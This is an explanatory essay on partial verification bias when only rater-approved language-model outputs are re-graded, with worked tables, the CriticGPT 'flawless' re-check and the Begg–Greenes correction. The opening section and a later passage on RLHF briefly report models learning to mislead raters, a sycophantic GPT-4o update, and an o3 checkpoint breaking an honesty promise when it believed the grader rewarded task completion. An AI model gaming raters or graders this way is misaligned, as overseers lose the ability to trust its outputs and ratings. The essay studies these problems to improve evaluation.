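# Partial verification bias when only rater-approved model outputs are re-graded

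## Rater errors and what checking only accepted outputs leaves unknown

Partial verification bias is a distortion in estimates of a test's accuracy that arises when researchers check only some of the test's results against a better standard and the result itself influenced which ones they checked. The name comes from diagnostic medicine. A hospital studying how well a scan detects cancer will usually have biopsies from patients whose scans looked suspicious and few or none from everyone else, so error rates computed from the biopsied patients alone can be badly off. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) traces the idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who wrote of "work-up bias" in 1978, and to Begg and Greenes, who wrote of "verification bias" in 1983.

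The same arrangement occurs in language model evaluation. Ordinary raters, usually short of time, accept or reject a model's outputs, and experts later check the accepted outputs more carefully. The experts' results are informative, but people can easily mistake them for a measurement of how often the raters make errors.

Rater errors matter because rater verdicts shape the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it, people judge a model's outputs, typically by comparing two at a time. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. An algorithm then adjusts the language model toward outputs with a high predicted reward, minus a penalty for moving far from its starting point. An accept-or-reject verdict is a simpler form of the same judgment. Correctness affects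 this training only through raters' judgments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that raters overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive or long, so training can raise approval by making wrong outputs more acceptable to raters instead of making outputs correct. A model can exploit raters in this way without intending to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light optimisation makes a flaw more common if outputs with the flaw earn a higher average reward than outputs without it.

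OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company thinks this signal probably helped make the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it withdrew the update within days. More recent evidence concerns automated graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training and instilled beliefs about what its grader rewarded. The model broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

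### Four rates from one table

Measuring rater error requires both the rater's verdict and a more careful reference grade for each output, such as one from an expert without a time limit or from a full set of software tests. Reference grades can also be wrong, but treating them as correct makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 600 correct and 400 wrong. Raters accept 540 of the correct outputs and 160 of the wrong ones.

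| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by raters | 540 | 160 | 700 |
| Rejected by raters | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Medical testing terms apply to raters if "accepted" is treated as a positive test and "correct" as disease present. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability of a positive test given disease, specificity as the probability of a negative test given no disease, and positive predictive value as the probability of disease given a positive test. The rates that matter for raters are the complements of these probabilities, plus one calculated over all outputs.

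| Rate | Meaning | In the example | Medical equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Share of wrong outputs that raters accept | 160/400 = 40% | 1 − specificity |
| False-negative rate | Share of correct outputs that raters reject | 60/600 = 10% | 1 − sensitivity |
| Error share among accepted outputs | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 160/700 = 22.9% | 1 − positive predictive value |
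| Accepted-and-wrong rate | Share of all outputs that are both accepted and wrong | 160/1,000 = 16% | False referral probability |

Three of these fractions have the same numerator, the 160 outputs, and differ only in their denominators. People mix them up in print. *Mining or Synthesis?*, a 2026 paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, defines a verifier's "conditional false positive rate" as the probability that it passes a wrong answer. The paper also uses "false-positive rate" for the probability that a passed answer is wrong, which is the error share.

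The distinction matters because the error share depends on the model as well as on the raters. Suppose the same raters, who accept 40% of wrong outputs and reject 10% of correct ones, grade a weaker model that gets only 300 outputs right and 700 wrong. They accept 270 correct outputs and 280 wrong ones, so the error share rises from 22.9% to 50.9% even though the raters' own error rates haven't changed. *Mining or Synthesis?* describes the same effect in its own setting. When a model needs many attempts before one answer passes, that answer is more likely to be wrong, even if the verifier's conditional false-positive rate stays the same. Human checks in that paper found that the share of passed answers that were wrong rose from 28% to 35% to 49% as the number of attempts increased.

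The claim that a model exploits raters concerns how they judge wrong outputs, so the natural measure is the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues compared before and after RLHF. The false-negative rate also matters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) raises the worry that labelers who cannot follow an answer may rate it very poorly even when it is correct or insightful, and training on such ratings would push the model away from good work.

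### What goes wrong when experts see only the accepted pile

Doctors often have strong reasons for leaving negative results unchecked. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) list several in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. When a scan finds no lesion, the surgeon has nowhere to take a biopsy, and doctors consider it unethical to put low-risk patients through an invasive angiogram. Catalog of Bias' *Partial reference bias* cites a study of PET scans for lung nodules in which only patients with positive scans could have the biopsy.

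In machine learning, the general problem of seeing true labels only for accepted cases is called "selective labels". *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that come into being only with acceptance. Repayment or default can happen only if a bank grants the loan, whereas experts can still grade a rejected model output. The obstacles are limited expert time and a reasonable sense that accepted outputs are the ones that do damage, since they go into training data or reach users.

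Suppose the experts re-grade the 700 accepted outputs but none of the 300 rejected ones, and find 540 correct and 160 wrong. The naive estimate treats these 700 as a random sample of all 1,000 and computes both error rates from them. Arifin and Yusof call this complete case analysis. Of these 700, raters accepted all 160 wrong outputs, so the naive false-positive rate is 160/160, or 100%. They rejected none of the 540 correct ones, so the naive false-negative rate is 0%.

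Neither number contains any information about the raters. The naive false-positive rate would still be 100% if they had accepted one wrong output and rejected the other 399, or if they had decided by tossing a coin.

The bias is harder to notice when the re-graded set includes a few rejected outputs, because the naive false-positive rate is no longer a suspicious 100%. Suppose the experts also re-grade 30 of the 300 rejected outputs, and that these have the same make-up as the rest, 24 wrong and 6 correct. The naive false-positive rate becomes 160/(160 + 24), or 87%, and the naive false-negative rate becomes 6/(540 + 6), or 1.1%. A reader would conclude that the raters accept nearly every wrong output and almost never reject a correct one, when the true false-positive and false-negative rates are 40% and 10%.

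The two errors run in opposite directions because rejected outputs play a different part in each fraction. A wrong output that raters rejected belongs in the denominator of the false-positive rate. With only a tenth of these present, the denominator falls from 400 to 184 while the numerator stays at 160, and the rate comes out too high. A correct output that raters rejected belongs in the numerator of the false-negative rate, which falls from 60 to 6 while the denominator hardly moves, and the rate comes out too low. If *r* is the fraction of rejected outputs that experts re-grade, the naive rates are

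- false-positive: 160 / (160 + 240*r*)
- false-negative: 60*r* / (540 + 60*r*)

and they reach the truth only at *r* = 1. Even at *r* = 0.5, which would be a generous study, they stand at 57% and 5.3%.

Alonzo describes a very similar case with a screening test: 1,000 people, a tenth of them ill, with a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. Checking every positive result and a tenth of the negative ones gives an apparent sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 47%. For a rater, this means the false-negative rate appears to fall from 20% to 2% and the false-positive rate appears to rise from 10% to 53%. The bias can even reverse the conclusion about a test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine 500 screened patients, with biopsies for 75 of the 100 who had abnormal images and 40 of the 400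 who had normal ones. Sensitivity is 91% and specificity 58% among the biopsied patients alone, but 57% and 91% after correction.

Sources differ a little on how predictable the direction of the bias is. A review of bias in radiology, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, and a scoping review, *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, both give the direction just described, whereas Catalog of Bias warns that it is generally difficult to predict. Both can be right. If experts re-grade a larger share of accepted outputs than rejected ones, and choose at random within each group, the direction follows mathematically. If they instead choose outputs within a group by some other sign of trouble, the direction is no longer certain.

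Even careful people don't seem to notice this mistake reliably. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had verification bias that their authors had not recognised. It also cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, which found the bias in 54%.

### What the accepted outputs do establish

Re-grading only the accepted outputs is enough to estimate the error share among them. That share is 160/700, or 22.9%, and no rejected output enters the fraction. Alonzo makes the same observation about his screening test, where the positive predictive value is 47% whether one uses the full data or only the checked patients. The error share may be the number that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a set of approved answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends a random review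 of the cases that an automated judge did not flag, because a judge cannot flag failures it does not detect. Such a review re-grades accepted outputs and so estimates their error share.

To estimate the error share among accepted outputs without bias, the experts must re-grade all of those outputs or a random sample of them. De Groot and colleagues note that predictive values stay unbiased only when the test result alone determines who gets checked. If experts pick accepted outputs that look doubtful, so that a wrong one is twice as likely to be picked as a correct one, the estimated error share is about 37% instead of 22.9%. The experts' grades must also be independent of the raters' verdicts. This is hard to ensure here, because an expert who receives only accepted outputs can infer that the rater approved them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* calls for auditors who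 do not know the judge's verdict, and cites a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

With a count of all outputs, including the rejected ones, we can also calculate the accepted-and-wrong rate, which is 160 of 1,000, or 16%. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, calls the equivalent rate in medical testing the false referral probability. He recommends it for what he terms extreme verification bias, in which no negative results are checked and the usual true- and false-positive rates "are not estimable".

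Broemeling also shows that one can still compare two tests given to the same patients. The false referral probability is the false-positive rate multiplied by the share of patients without the disease. That share is unknown, but it is the same for both tests, so it cancels out in the ratio of their false referral probabilities. In his hypothetical data on 82 patients, 13 healthy people had a positive CT scan and 17 had a positive MRI, so CT's false-positive rate is about three quarters of MRI's, although neither rate can be calculated. Two groups of raters who judge the same outputs could be compared in the same way, provided experts re-grade everything that either group accepts. This method doesn't work for outputs from two different models, or from one model at two stages of training, because the number of wrong outputs may differ.

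### How far the unchecked outputs could move the rates

When only accepted outputs are re-graded, the data still limit what the two error rates can be. Kosinski and Barnhart (2003), in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test*, proposed filling in the missing reference grades in every possible way to find every pair of sensitivity and specificity values consistent with the observed data. They named the set of these pairs the test ignorance region.

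In the running example only one thing is missing: how many of the 300 rejected outputs are wrong. Call that number *w*. The wrong outputs then total 160 + *w*, and the correct ones 540 + (300 − *w*). This gives

- false-positive rate = 160 / (160 + *w*)
- false-negative rate = (300 − *w*) / (840 − *w*)

where *w* can be anything from 0 to 300.

| Wrong outputs among the 300 rejected | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
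|---|---|---|
| 300 (every rejection was right) | 34.8% | 0% |
| 240 (the true number) | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| 0 (every rejection was a mistake) | 100% | 35.7% |

The false-positive rate therefore lies between 34.8% and 100%, and the false-negative rate between 0% and 35.7%. Both rates depend on the same unknown and rise and fall together, so a study cannot combine the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other.

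These limits are wide, but they rule out the possibility that these raters accept only a fifth of wrong outputs, whatever the rejected outputs contain. How much the limits exclude depends on how many outputs the raters rejected. If the error share among accepted outputs stays at 22.9% and raters accept 950 of 1,000 outputs, the false-positive rate must be at least 81% and the false-negative rate at most 6.4%. If they accept only 100, the limits are about 2.5% and 92%, which rule out very little.

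More data of the same kind will not narrow the range. With 100,000 outputs in the same proportions, experts would estimate the 22.9% more precisely, but the limits for the other two rates would stay the same. It also does not help to assume that the reference grades are missing at random, meaning that whether an output was re-graded does not depend on its correctness once the verdict is known. Accepted-only re-grading already satisfies that assumption, because the verdict alone determines which outputs are re-graded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) combines the assumption with a second one, overlap, to derive exact estimates. Overlap requires cases of every recorded kind to have some chance of being labelled, and rejected outputs have none here. The standard method, the Begg–Greenes correction, needs at least some re-graded rejections.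 Without them, the experts would check the same 700 outputs whether the raters had rejected 240 wrong outputs or 240 good ones.

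## ChatGPT training answers rated flawless

In 2024 OpenAI re-checked some ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had already called "flawless". *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the re-check in one paragraph. The paper is mainly about CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to read a question and an answer and comment on what is wrong with the answer.

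McAleese and colleagues took "a large subset" of the flawless-rated training answers and had CriticGPT write one critique of each. If the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. Most of the tasks did not involve code, although OpenAI had trained CriticGPT to criticise code. They report finding "hundreds of errors" in total, but not how many answers CriticGPT critiqued or flagged, or how they chose the subset.

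If "flawless" counts as accepted, this exercise re-graded only accepted outputs. Because the low-rated answers weren't re-graded, it doesn't give the first raters' false-positive or false-negative rate. It doesn't quite give the share of accepted outputs that contain errors either, because contractors saw only the answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

### What the critic's selection does to the 24%

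The 24% is a share of the flagged answers, and the share of all flawless answers that contain an error could be much lower. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's CriticGPT uses generative AI to spot errors in generative AI's outputs* (2024) misreported the figure, saying that CriticGPT had found errors in 24% of the "flawless" datasets.

In the running example, 160 of the 700 accepted outputs are wrong. Suppose a critic flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones.

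| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the critic | 96 | 54 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 64 | 486 | 550 |
| All accepted outputs | 160 | 540 | 700 |

Reviewers who see only the flagged outputs find errors in 96 of 150, or 64%. Dividing those 96 errors by all 700 accepted outputs gives 13.7%. The true error rate is 22.9%. The first figure is too high because the critic flags outputs that are more likely to be wrong, and the second is too low because it leaves out the 64 errors the critic missed.

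The same reasoning puts limits on OpenAI's result. Let *f* be the fraction of answers rated flawless that CriticGPT flagged. Confirmed errors then make up 0.24*f* of all answers rated flawless, which is 2.4% if CriticGPT flagged a tenth of them and 12% if it flagged half. If the contractors' grades were right and CriticGPT was at least as likely to flag a wrong answer as a correct one, the true error share is between 0.24*f* and 24%, but *f* is unpublished. Grading a random sample of the unflagged answers would have given an estimate of the true share. In the example, reviewing 55 of the 550 unflagged outputs should find six or seven errors, and multiplying by ten gives roughly the 64 that were missed.

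In a separate replication without critiques, McAleese and colleagues found that a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first had rated flawless. The rate with critiques was about four times as high, but the two groups may not have seen the same kind of answers, so the difference may not show how much critiques helped people find errors. If the second contractors in the replication saw an ordinary sample of answers rated flawless, CriticGPT could have produced the whole difference just by flagging wrong answers about five times as often as correct ones. If both groups saw flagged answers, the difference comes from critiques leading reviewers either to notice real errors they would otherwise have missed or to agree with criticisms they should have dismissed.

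### Reviewers who can see the critique

In its announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about problems that CriticGPT invented. Later experiments suggest the effect is common. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, those who saw a language model's suggested labels shifted their own toward them. The model also scored much better against those labels than against labels from unassisted people, so a critic will probably look more accurate than it is when its judges have just read its critiques. An experiment with over 1,300 teachers, described in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is closer to the contractor's situation. Teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it.

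Reviewers' accuracy seems to depend heavily on what they are shown. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) asked people to judge the factual accuracy of sentences that an AI fact-checker had rated with low confidence. Showing them search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made them less accurate than unassisted raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. In a later round, with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A CriticGPT critique is more like the reasoning and verdict than the evidence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*) found a similar pattern when they showed people a model's two most likely answers with explanations. Accuracy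 on the questions where the model was least confident rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. They did not get significantly better at rejecting wrong ones.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they followed a debate between AI systems. A debate gives judges the case for and against an answer, whereas CriticGPT's reviewers got only the case against. However, a one-round debate brought no improvement in Jain and colleagues' experiment. More research time doesn't reliably help, since participants in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) became more confident in an AI system's answers after searching online, even when the answers were wrong.

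OpenAI has since replaced CriticGPT, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its successor can read a whole code repository and run the code, and OpenAI chose to tune it to raise fewer false alarms even though it would miss more bugs. It comments on 36% of the code changes that OpenAI's Codex cloud agent writes on its own, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change something. Like the 24%, the 46% covers only what the reviewer flagged, so it doesn't show how many of the other 64% of changes contain bugs.

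### Why the error share might be enough

OpenAI arguably never needed the raters' error rates. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong can be calculated without any assumption about the rejected ones, and it describes the answers that training rewards. A team cleaning its training data needs to know how many of its top-rated answers are wrong and which ones. It can remove or re-label those without knowing what share of all wrong answers the raters accepted. If the model is rarely wrong, even a high false-positive rate does little damage.

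I have no objection to this as an argument for cleaning data, but using the same number to judge raters is a problem.

 As the earlier example of a weaker model showed, the error share also depends on how often the model is wrong. If *p* is the share of all outputs that are wrong, then

- error share = *p* × FPR / (*p* × FPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FNR))

where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. In the running example *p* is 0.4, and the formula gives 22.9%. Now suppose that further training cuts the wrong outputs from 400 to 200 in 1,000, but makes the remaining ones more convincing, so that raters accept 60% of them instead of 40%. Raters still accept 90% of the correct outputs. They now accept 120 wrong outputs and 720 correct ones, and the error share falls to 14.3%. The training data has become cleaner while the raters have become easier to fool, and a study of accepted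 outputs would record only the improvement.

The error share also leaves out the 60 correct outputs that raters rejected in the original example, so it doesn't fully describe the training data.

### Errors planted in advance

A more direct way to measure false positives is to plant errors and count how many the raters miss. The researchers know which outputs contain planted errors before the raters see them, so they don't have to re-grade anything, and the raters' verdicts can't affect which errors are counted. Software engineers have used this method for decades. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) credits it to Mills, who in 1972 had one member of a testing team plant errors for another to find, then used the share found to estimate how many natural errors remained.

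McAleese and colleagues built one of their two main test sets by having contractors edit ChatGPT's code to introduce subtle bugs and describe each one. The contractors also tried to ensure that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed code containing these bugs, typically spending around fifty minutes per answer. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did. The written descriptions helped with grading, since contractors agreed far more often on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than on the critique's other qualities.

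The share of planted bugs that these reviewers missed still doesn't measure the false-positive rate of the raters who marked answers "flawless". The reviewers had the different task of writing a critique, and they probably had more time. McAleese and colleagues also acknowledge that the planted bugs were unlike the model's own mistakes.

Language models can miss real bugs much more often than artificial ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models review hardware designs containing either a real bug written by another language model or an artificial bug made by changing a single operator. On the same 42 designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, so a test using only artificial bugs would have understated their miss rate by about a factor of three. CriticGPT's inserted bugs may have the opposite effect, because contractors chose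 them to be hard to find. The choice of errors also affects scores in other fields. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system caught 71. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, so a test with more deleted information would have produced lower scores.

A set containing only planted errors can't give a false-negative rate, because it has no correct outputs for a model to reject. Mahmud therefore paired each buggy design with a correct one. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, while models rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones.

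Planting errors can also help correct for the real errors a critic misses. In the example above, a critic that catches 60% of planted errors and flags 96 real ones has probably missed some, and dividing 96 by 0.6 gives the full 160. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports the numbers needed for this calculation. The study used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published, peer-reviewed AI papers, and it flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. People confirmed 263 of 316 flagged mistakes (83.2%), and the system caught 60% of 90 planted ones. These figures suggest about 6.5 real mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6). The estimate is rough because the 316 came only from papers with a potentially serious flagged mistake, and because it assumes that real mistakes are as easy to catch as planted ones.

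That assumption is especially doubtful when training teaches a model to exploit raters. Such training changes the model's own errors but not a fixed set of planted ones, so raters could catch the same share of planted bugs before and after a round of RLHF even if the model's own bugs had become much harder to see. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, which should make the planted bugs more like natural ones.

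### Errors that raters had already caught

The second main test set contains natural errors, which are programming answers that a rater scored low and criticised for a clear problem. This set is also selected, but in the opposite direction from the flawless answers. It includes only errors that a rater noticed, so the original raters' miss rate on it is zero by construction. McAleese and colleagues describe these bugs as typically easier for people to spot, and found them less severe on average than the inserted ones.

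New raters will also look better on such a set than they are. Suppose half of the 400 wrong outputs in the running example contain obvious errors, which raters accept 10% of the time, and half contain subtle errors, which they accept 70% of the time. Raters then accept 20 + 140 = 160 wrong outputs, as before, and reject 240, of which 180 have obvious errors and 60 have subtle ones. If new raters with the same ability see only those 240, they accept 18 + 42 = 60. Their false-positive rate appears to be 25%, but it would be 40% on all 400 wrong outputs.

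The same example is a reason to treat the 6% from OpenAI's replication with caution. A second group of raters with equal ability would catch only 60 of the 160 wrong outputs that the first group accepted, because most of those errors are subtle. The second group may also mark down some correct answers.

Critics face a related problem when researchers score them against errors that people have already found. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that software maintainers had fixed over 18 months and asked AI agents to search the original code. The agents found fewer than 21% of these bugs, and fewer than 9% of their reports matched one. Yet human and AI judges considered about 85% of the reports valid. Most of the agents' findings were real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed, and scoring against only the known bugs would have counted them as mistakes.

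McAleese and colleagues ran one experiment on natural errors that no rater had selected. They gave contractors two ChatGPT solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. Finding such pairs took many samples from the model, so the problems were unusually hard, and choosing between two solutions is a different task from accepting or rejecting one.

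## Liver scans and the Begg–Greenes correction

We can estimate both of the raters' error rates once experts have re-graded some rejected outputs as well as accepted ones. The usual method is the correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It includes patients who took the test but were never checked for disease, whom the naive estimate leaves out. Counting their results shows how common positives and negatives were before doctors chose whom to check.

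Statisticians often test such corrections on liver scans from Drum and Christacopoulos (1972), *Hepatic Scintigraphy in Clinical Decision Making*, which was published before the bias had a name. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, describe hepatic scintigraphy as an imaging test for liver cancer. Of the 650 patients scanned, 344 also had a pathological examination of the liver, which serves as the reference grade.

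| | Diseased | Not diseased | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scan | 231 | 32 | 166 | 429 |
| Negative scan | 27 | 54 | 140 | 221 |
| Total | 258 | 86 | 306 | 650 |

Doctors checked 61% of the patients with positive scans and 37% of those with negative scans. Among the checked patients, 231 of the 258 with disease had a positive scan, for a naive sensitivity of 89.5%, and 54 of the 86 without disease had a negative scan, for a naive specificity of 62.8%.

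### From Bayes' rule to a corrected rate

In symbols, with D for disease, sensitivity is P(+ | D). Choosing patients by scan result distorts it, but not P(D | +) or P(D | −), the shares with disease among patients who had the same scan result. Bayes' rule expresses sensitivity in terms of these undistorted shares:

1. By definition, P(+ | D) = P(+ and D) / P(D).
2. The numerator is P(+ and D) = P(+) × P(D | +).
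3. Every diseased patient had either a positive or a negative scan, so P(D) = P(+) × P(D | +) + P(−) × P(D | −).
4. Therefore P(+ | D) = P(+) × P(D | +) / [P(+) × P(D | +) + P(−) × P(D | −)].

P(+) and P(−) come from all 650 patients and are 429/650 and 221/650. The probability of disease given each scan result has to come from the checked patients, and is 231/263 for positive scans and 27/81 for negative ones. Applying these probabilities to all patients requires the missing-at-random assumption, that checked and unchecked patients with the same scan result are equally likely to be diseased.

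Multiplying through by 650 turns the probabilities into estimated numbers of patients:

| | Diseased | Not diseased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scan | 429 × 231/263 = 376.8 | 429 × 32/263 = 52.2 | 429 |
| Negative scan | 221 × 27/81 = 73.7 | 221 × 54/81 = 147.3 | 221 |

The corrected sensitivity is 376.8/(376.8 + 73.7), or 83.6%, and the corrected specificity is 147.3/(147.3 + 52.2), or 73.8%. The correction raises the false-negative rate from 10.5% to 16.4% and lowers the false-positive rate from 37.2% to 26.2%.

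### Weighting the checked patients

We can also get these numbers by letting each checked patient stand in for some unchecked ones. A patient with a positive scan had a 263/429 chance of being checked, so each checked one counts as 429/263, or 1.63 patients. Each checked patient with a negative scan counts as 221/81, or 2.73. The 231 diseased patients with positive scans then count as 376.8 and the 27 with negative scans as 73.7. These match the earlier figures because 231 × (429/263) equals 429 × (231/263), and the same rearrangement works for the negative scans.

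Alonzo traces this inverse-probability weighting to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work on sampling. The method is convenient for a team that re-grades model outputs, because the team can choose each output's probability of being re-graded and then knows the weights exactly.

The two methods can give different answers when the analyst has to use statistical models to estimate the probabilities they require. Begg–Greenes then needs a good model of which patients are diseased, and weighting needs a good model of which patients doctors check. Alonzo recommends "doubly robust" estimators, which use both models and give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct.

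### How precise the corrected rates are

The corrected false-positive rate depends on the share of outputs that raters accept, the error share among accepted outputs and the error share among rejected ones. Each is an estimate, and the standard error combines their uncertainties. In the raters' terms, the formula that Arifin and Yusof give in their tutorial is

- standard error = F(1 − F) × √[ N/(A × R) + c₁/(w₁ × m₁) + c₀/(w₀ × m₀) ]

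where F is the corrected false-positive rate, and A and R are the numbers of accepted and rejected outputs, which add up to N. Experts re-grade m₁ accepted outputs and find w₁ wrong and c₁ correct. They re-grade m₀ rejected outputs and find w₀ wrong and c₀ correct. For the false-negative rate, put that rate in place of F and swap each *w* with its *c*.

For the liver scans, this gives 95% intervals of 78.8% to 88.4% for sensitivity and 66.2% to 81.5% for specificity. The 81 checked patients with negative scans account for about three quarters of the variance in the sensitivity estimate, so checking more of them would have narrowed its interval most. The naive interval for sensitivity, 85.8% to 93.3%, is narrower but doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

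### The correction applied to raters

In the running example, experts re-graded all 700 accepted outputs and 30 of the 300 rejected ones. Of those 30, 24 were wrong and 6 were correct. This gave a naive false-positive rate of 87% and a naive false-negative rate of 1.1%. Suppose the experts picked those 30 at random.

The correction scales the 30 sampled rejections up to 300, giving 240 wrong and 60 correct rejected outputs. The false-positive rate is then 160/400, or 40%, and the false-negative rate is 60/600, or 10%. Both match the true values because the sample had the same proportion of correct outputs as the other rejections. A real sample would rarely match so well. If it contained 3 correct outputs, the estimates would be 37% and 5%, and if it contained 9, they would be 43% and 14%.

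| | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Limits with no rejected outputs re-graded | 34.8% to 100% | 0% to 35.7% |
| Corrected estimate with 30 re-graded | 40% | 10% |
| 95% interval with 30 re-graded | 33.7% to 46.3% | 3.4% to 16.6% |

With 30 rejections re-graded, the false-positive rate has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, and re-grading all 300 would only lower it to 2.4. The false-negative rate would improve much more, with its standard error falling from 3.3 points to 1.2. Correct outputs are a small minority of the rejections, so a sample of 30 contains only a handful of them, and the formula becomes unreliable as that number approaches zero. Cronin and Vickers studied this problem in simulations.

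If no rejected outputs are re-graded, the correction is undefined because the share of errors among them is 0/0, but software may still print an answer. The weighting formula adds up only re-graded outputs, all of which raters accepted, so it returns the naive false-positive rate of 100% and false-negative rate of 0%. A program that fills in missing grades might drop the verdict from its model, because the verdict never varies among the re-graded outputs. It would then fill in grades as if rejected outputs were correct as often as accepted ones, and report a false-positive rate of 70% and a false-negative rate of 30%, the same as for raters who accept 70% of outputs at random.

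The team could calculate both rates if it had an outside estimate of how many outputs are wrong. If that estimate were 400 of the 1,000, for example, 240 of the wrong outputs would have to be among the rejections. The rates would be only as accurate as the estimate.

### Missing at random, with and without other recorded facts

The missing-at-random assumption can also take in recorded facts other than the verdict. It then requires that two outputs with the same verdict and the same other facts have the same chance of being re-graded, even if one is correct and the other wrong. In symbols, with V for "re-graded", T for the verdict and X for the other facts:

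- P(V | T, X, correct) = P(V | T, X, wrong)

The assumption allows experts to re-grade accepted outputs far more often than rejected ones. Under a stronger condition, missing completely at random, re-grading doesn't depend on the verdict either, and the naive estimate needs no correction. The weaker assumption fails if experts choose outputs using an unrecorded sign of correctness, as doctors may when choosing which heart patients to examine further. Rochani, Samawi and colleagues (2015), in *Correction of Verification Bias using Log-Linear Models*, consider this failure most likely when checks come long after the test, when investigators at several institutions are involved, when patients vary widely or when the disease is poorly understood. The first two could easily apply to a re-grading project spread over months and several teams.

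Recording more facts, such as the rater's confidence, the rater's identity and the type of task, can make the assumption easier to defend. The analyst then applies the correction separately within each group of outputs that share these facts and adds up the estimated counts.

Suppose raters in the running example were unsure about 100 of their 300 rejections, and experts deliberately re-graded more of those.

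| Rejected outputs | Total | Re-graded | Correct among re-graded | Estimated correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater unsure | 100 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Rater confident | 200 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Sum of the two groups | 300 | 60 | 21 | 60 |
| Confidence ignored | 300 | 60 | 21 | 105 |

An analyst who ignored confidence would see that 21 of the 60 re-graded rejected outputs were correct and infer that 105 of all 300 rejected outputs were correct. The estimated false-positive rate would then be 45% and the false-negative rate 16%. Correcting within each confidence group recovers the true rates of 40% and 10%. To know that the groups contain 100 and 200 outputs, the team must have recorded confidence for every output, including those that experts never re-graded.

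Two levels of confidence, five task types and twenty raters make 200 groups of rejected outputs, most of which would contain no re-graded output. Alonzo and Pepe's 2005 extension replaces the groups with a regression that predicts each output's chance of being correct from its verdict and the recorded facts. The false-positive rate is then the sum of the predicted chances of being wrong over accepted outputs, divided by the same sum over all outputs. This method also assumes that the regression has the right form. Standard errors become more complicated, and Arifin and Yusof's tutorial recommends bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the data.

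### Imputation and resampling

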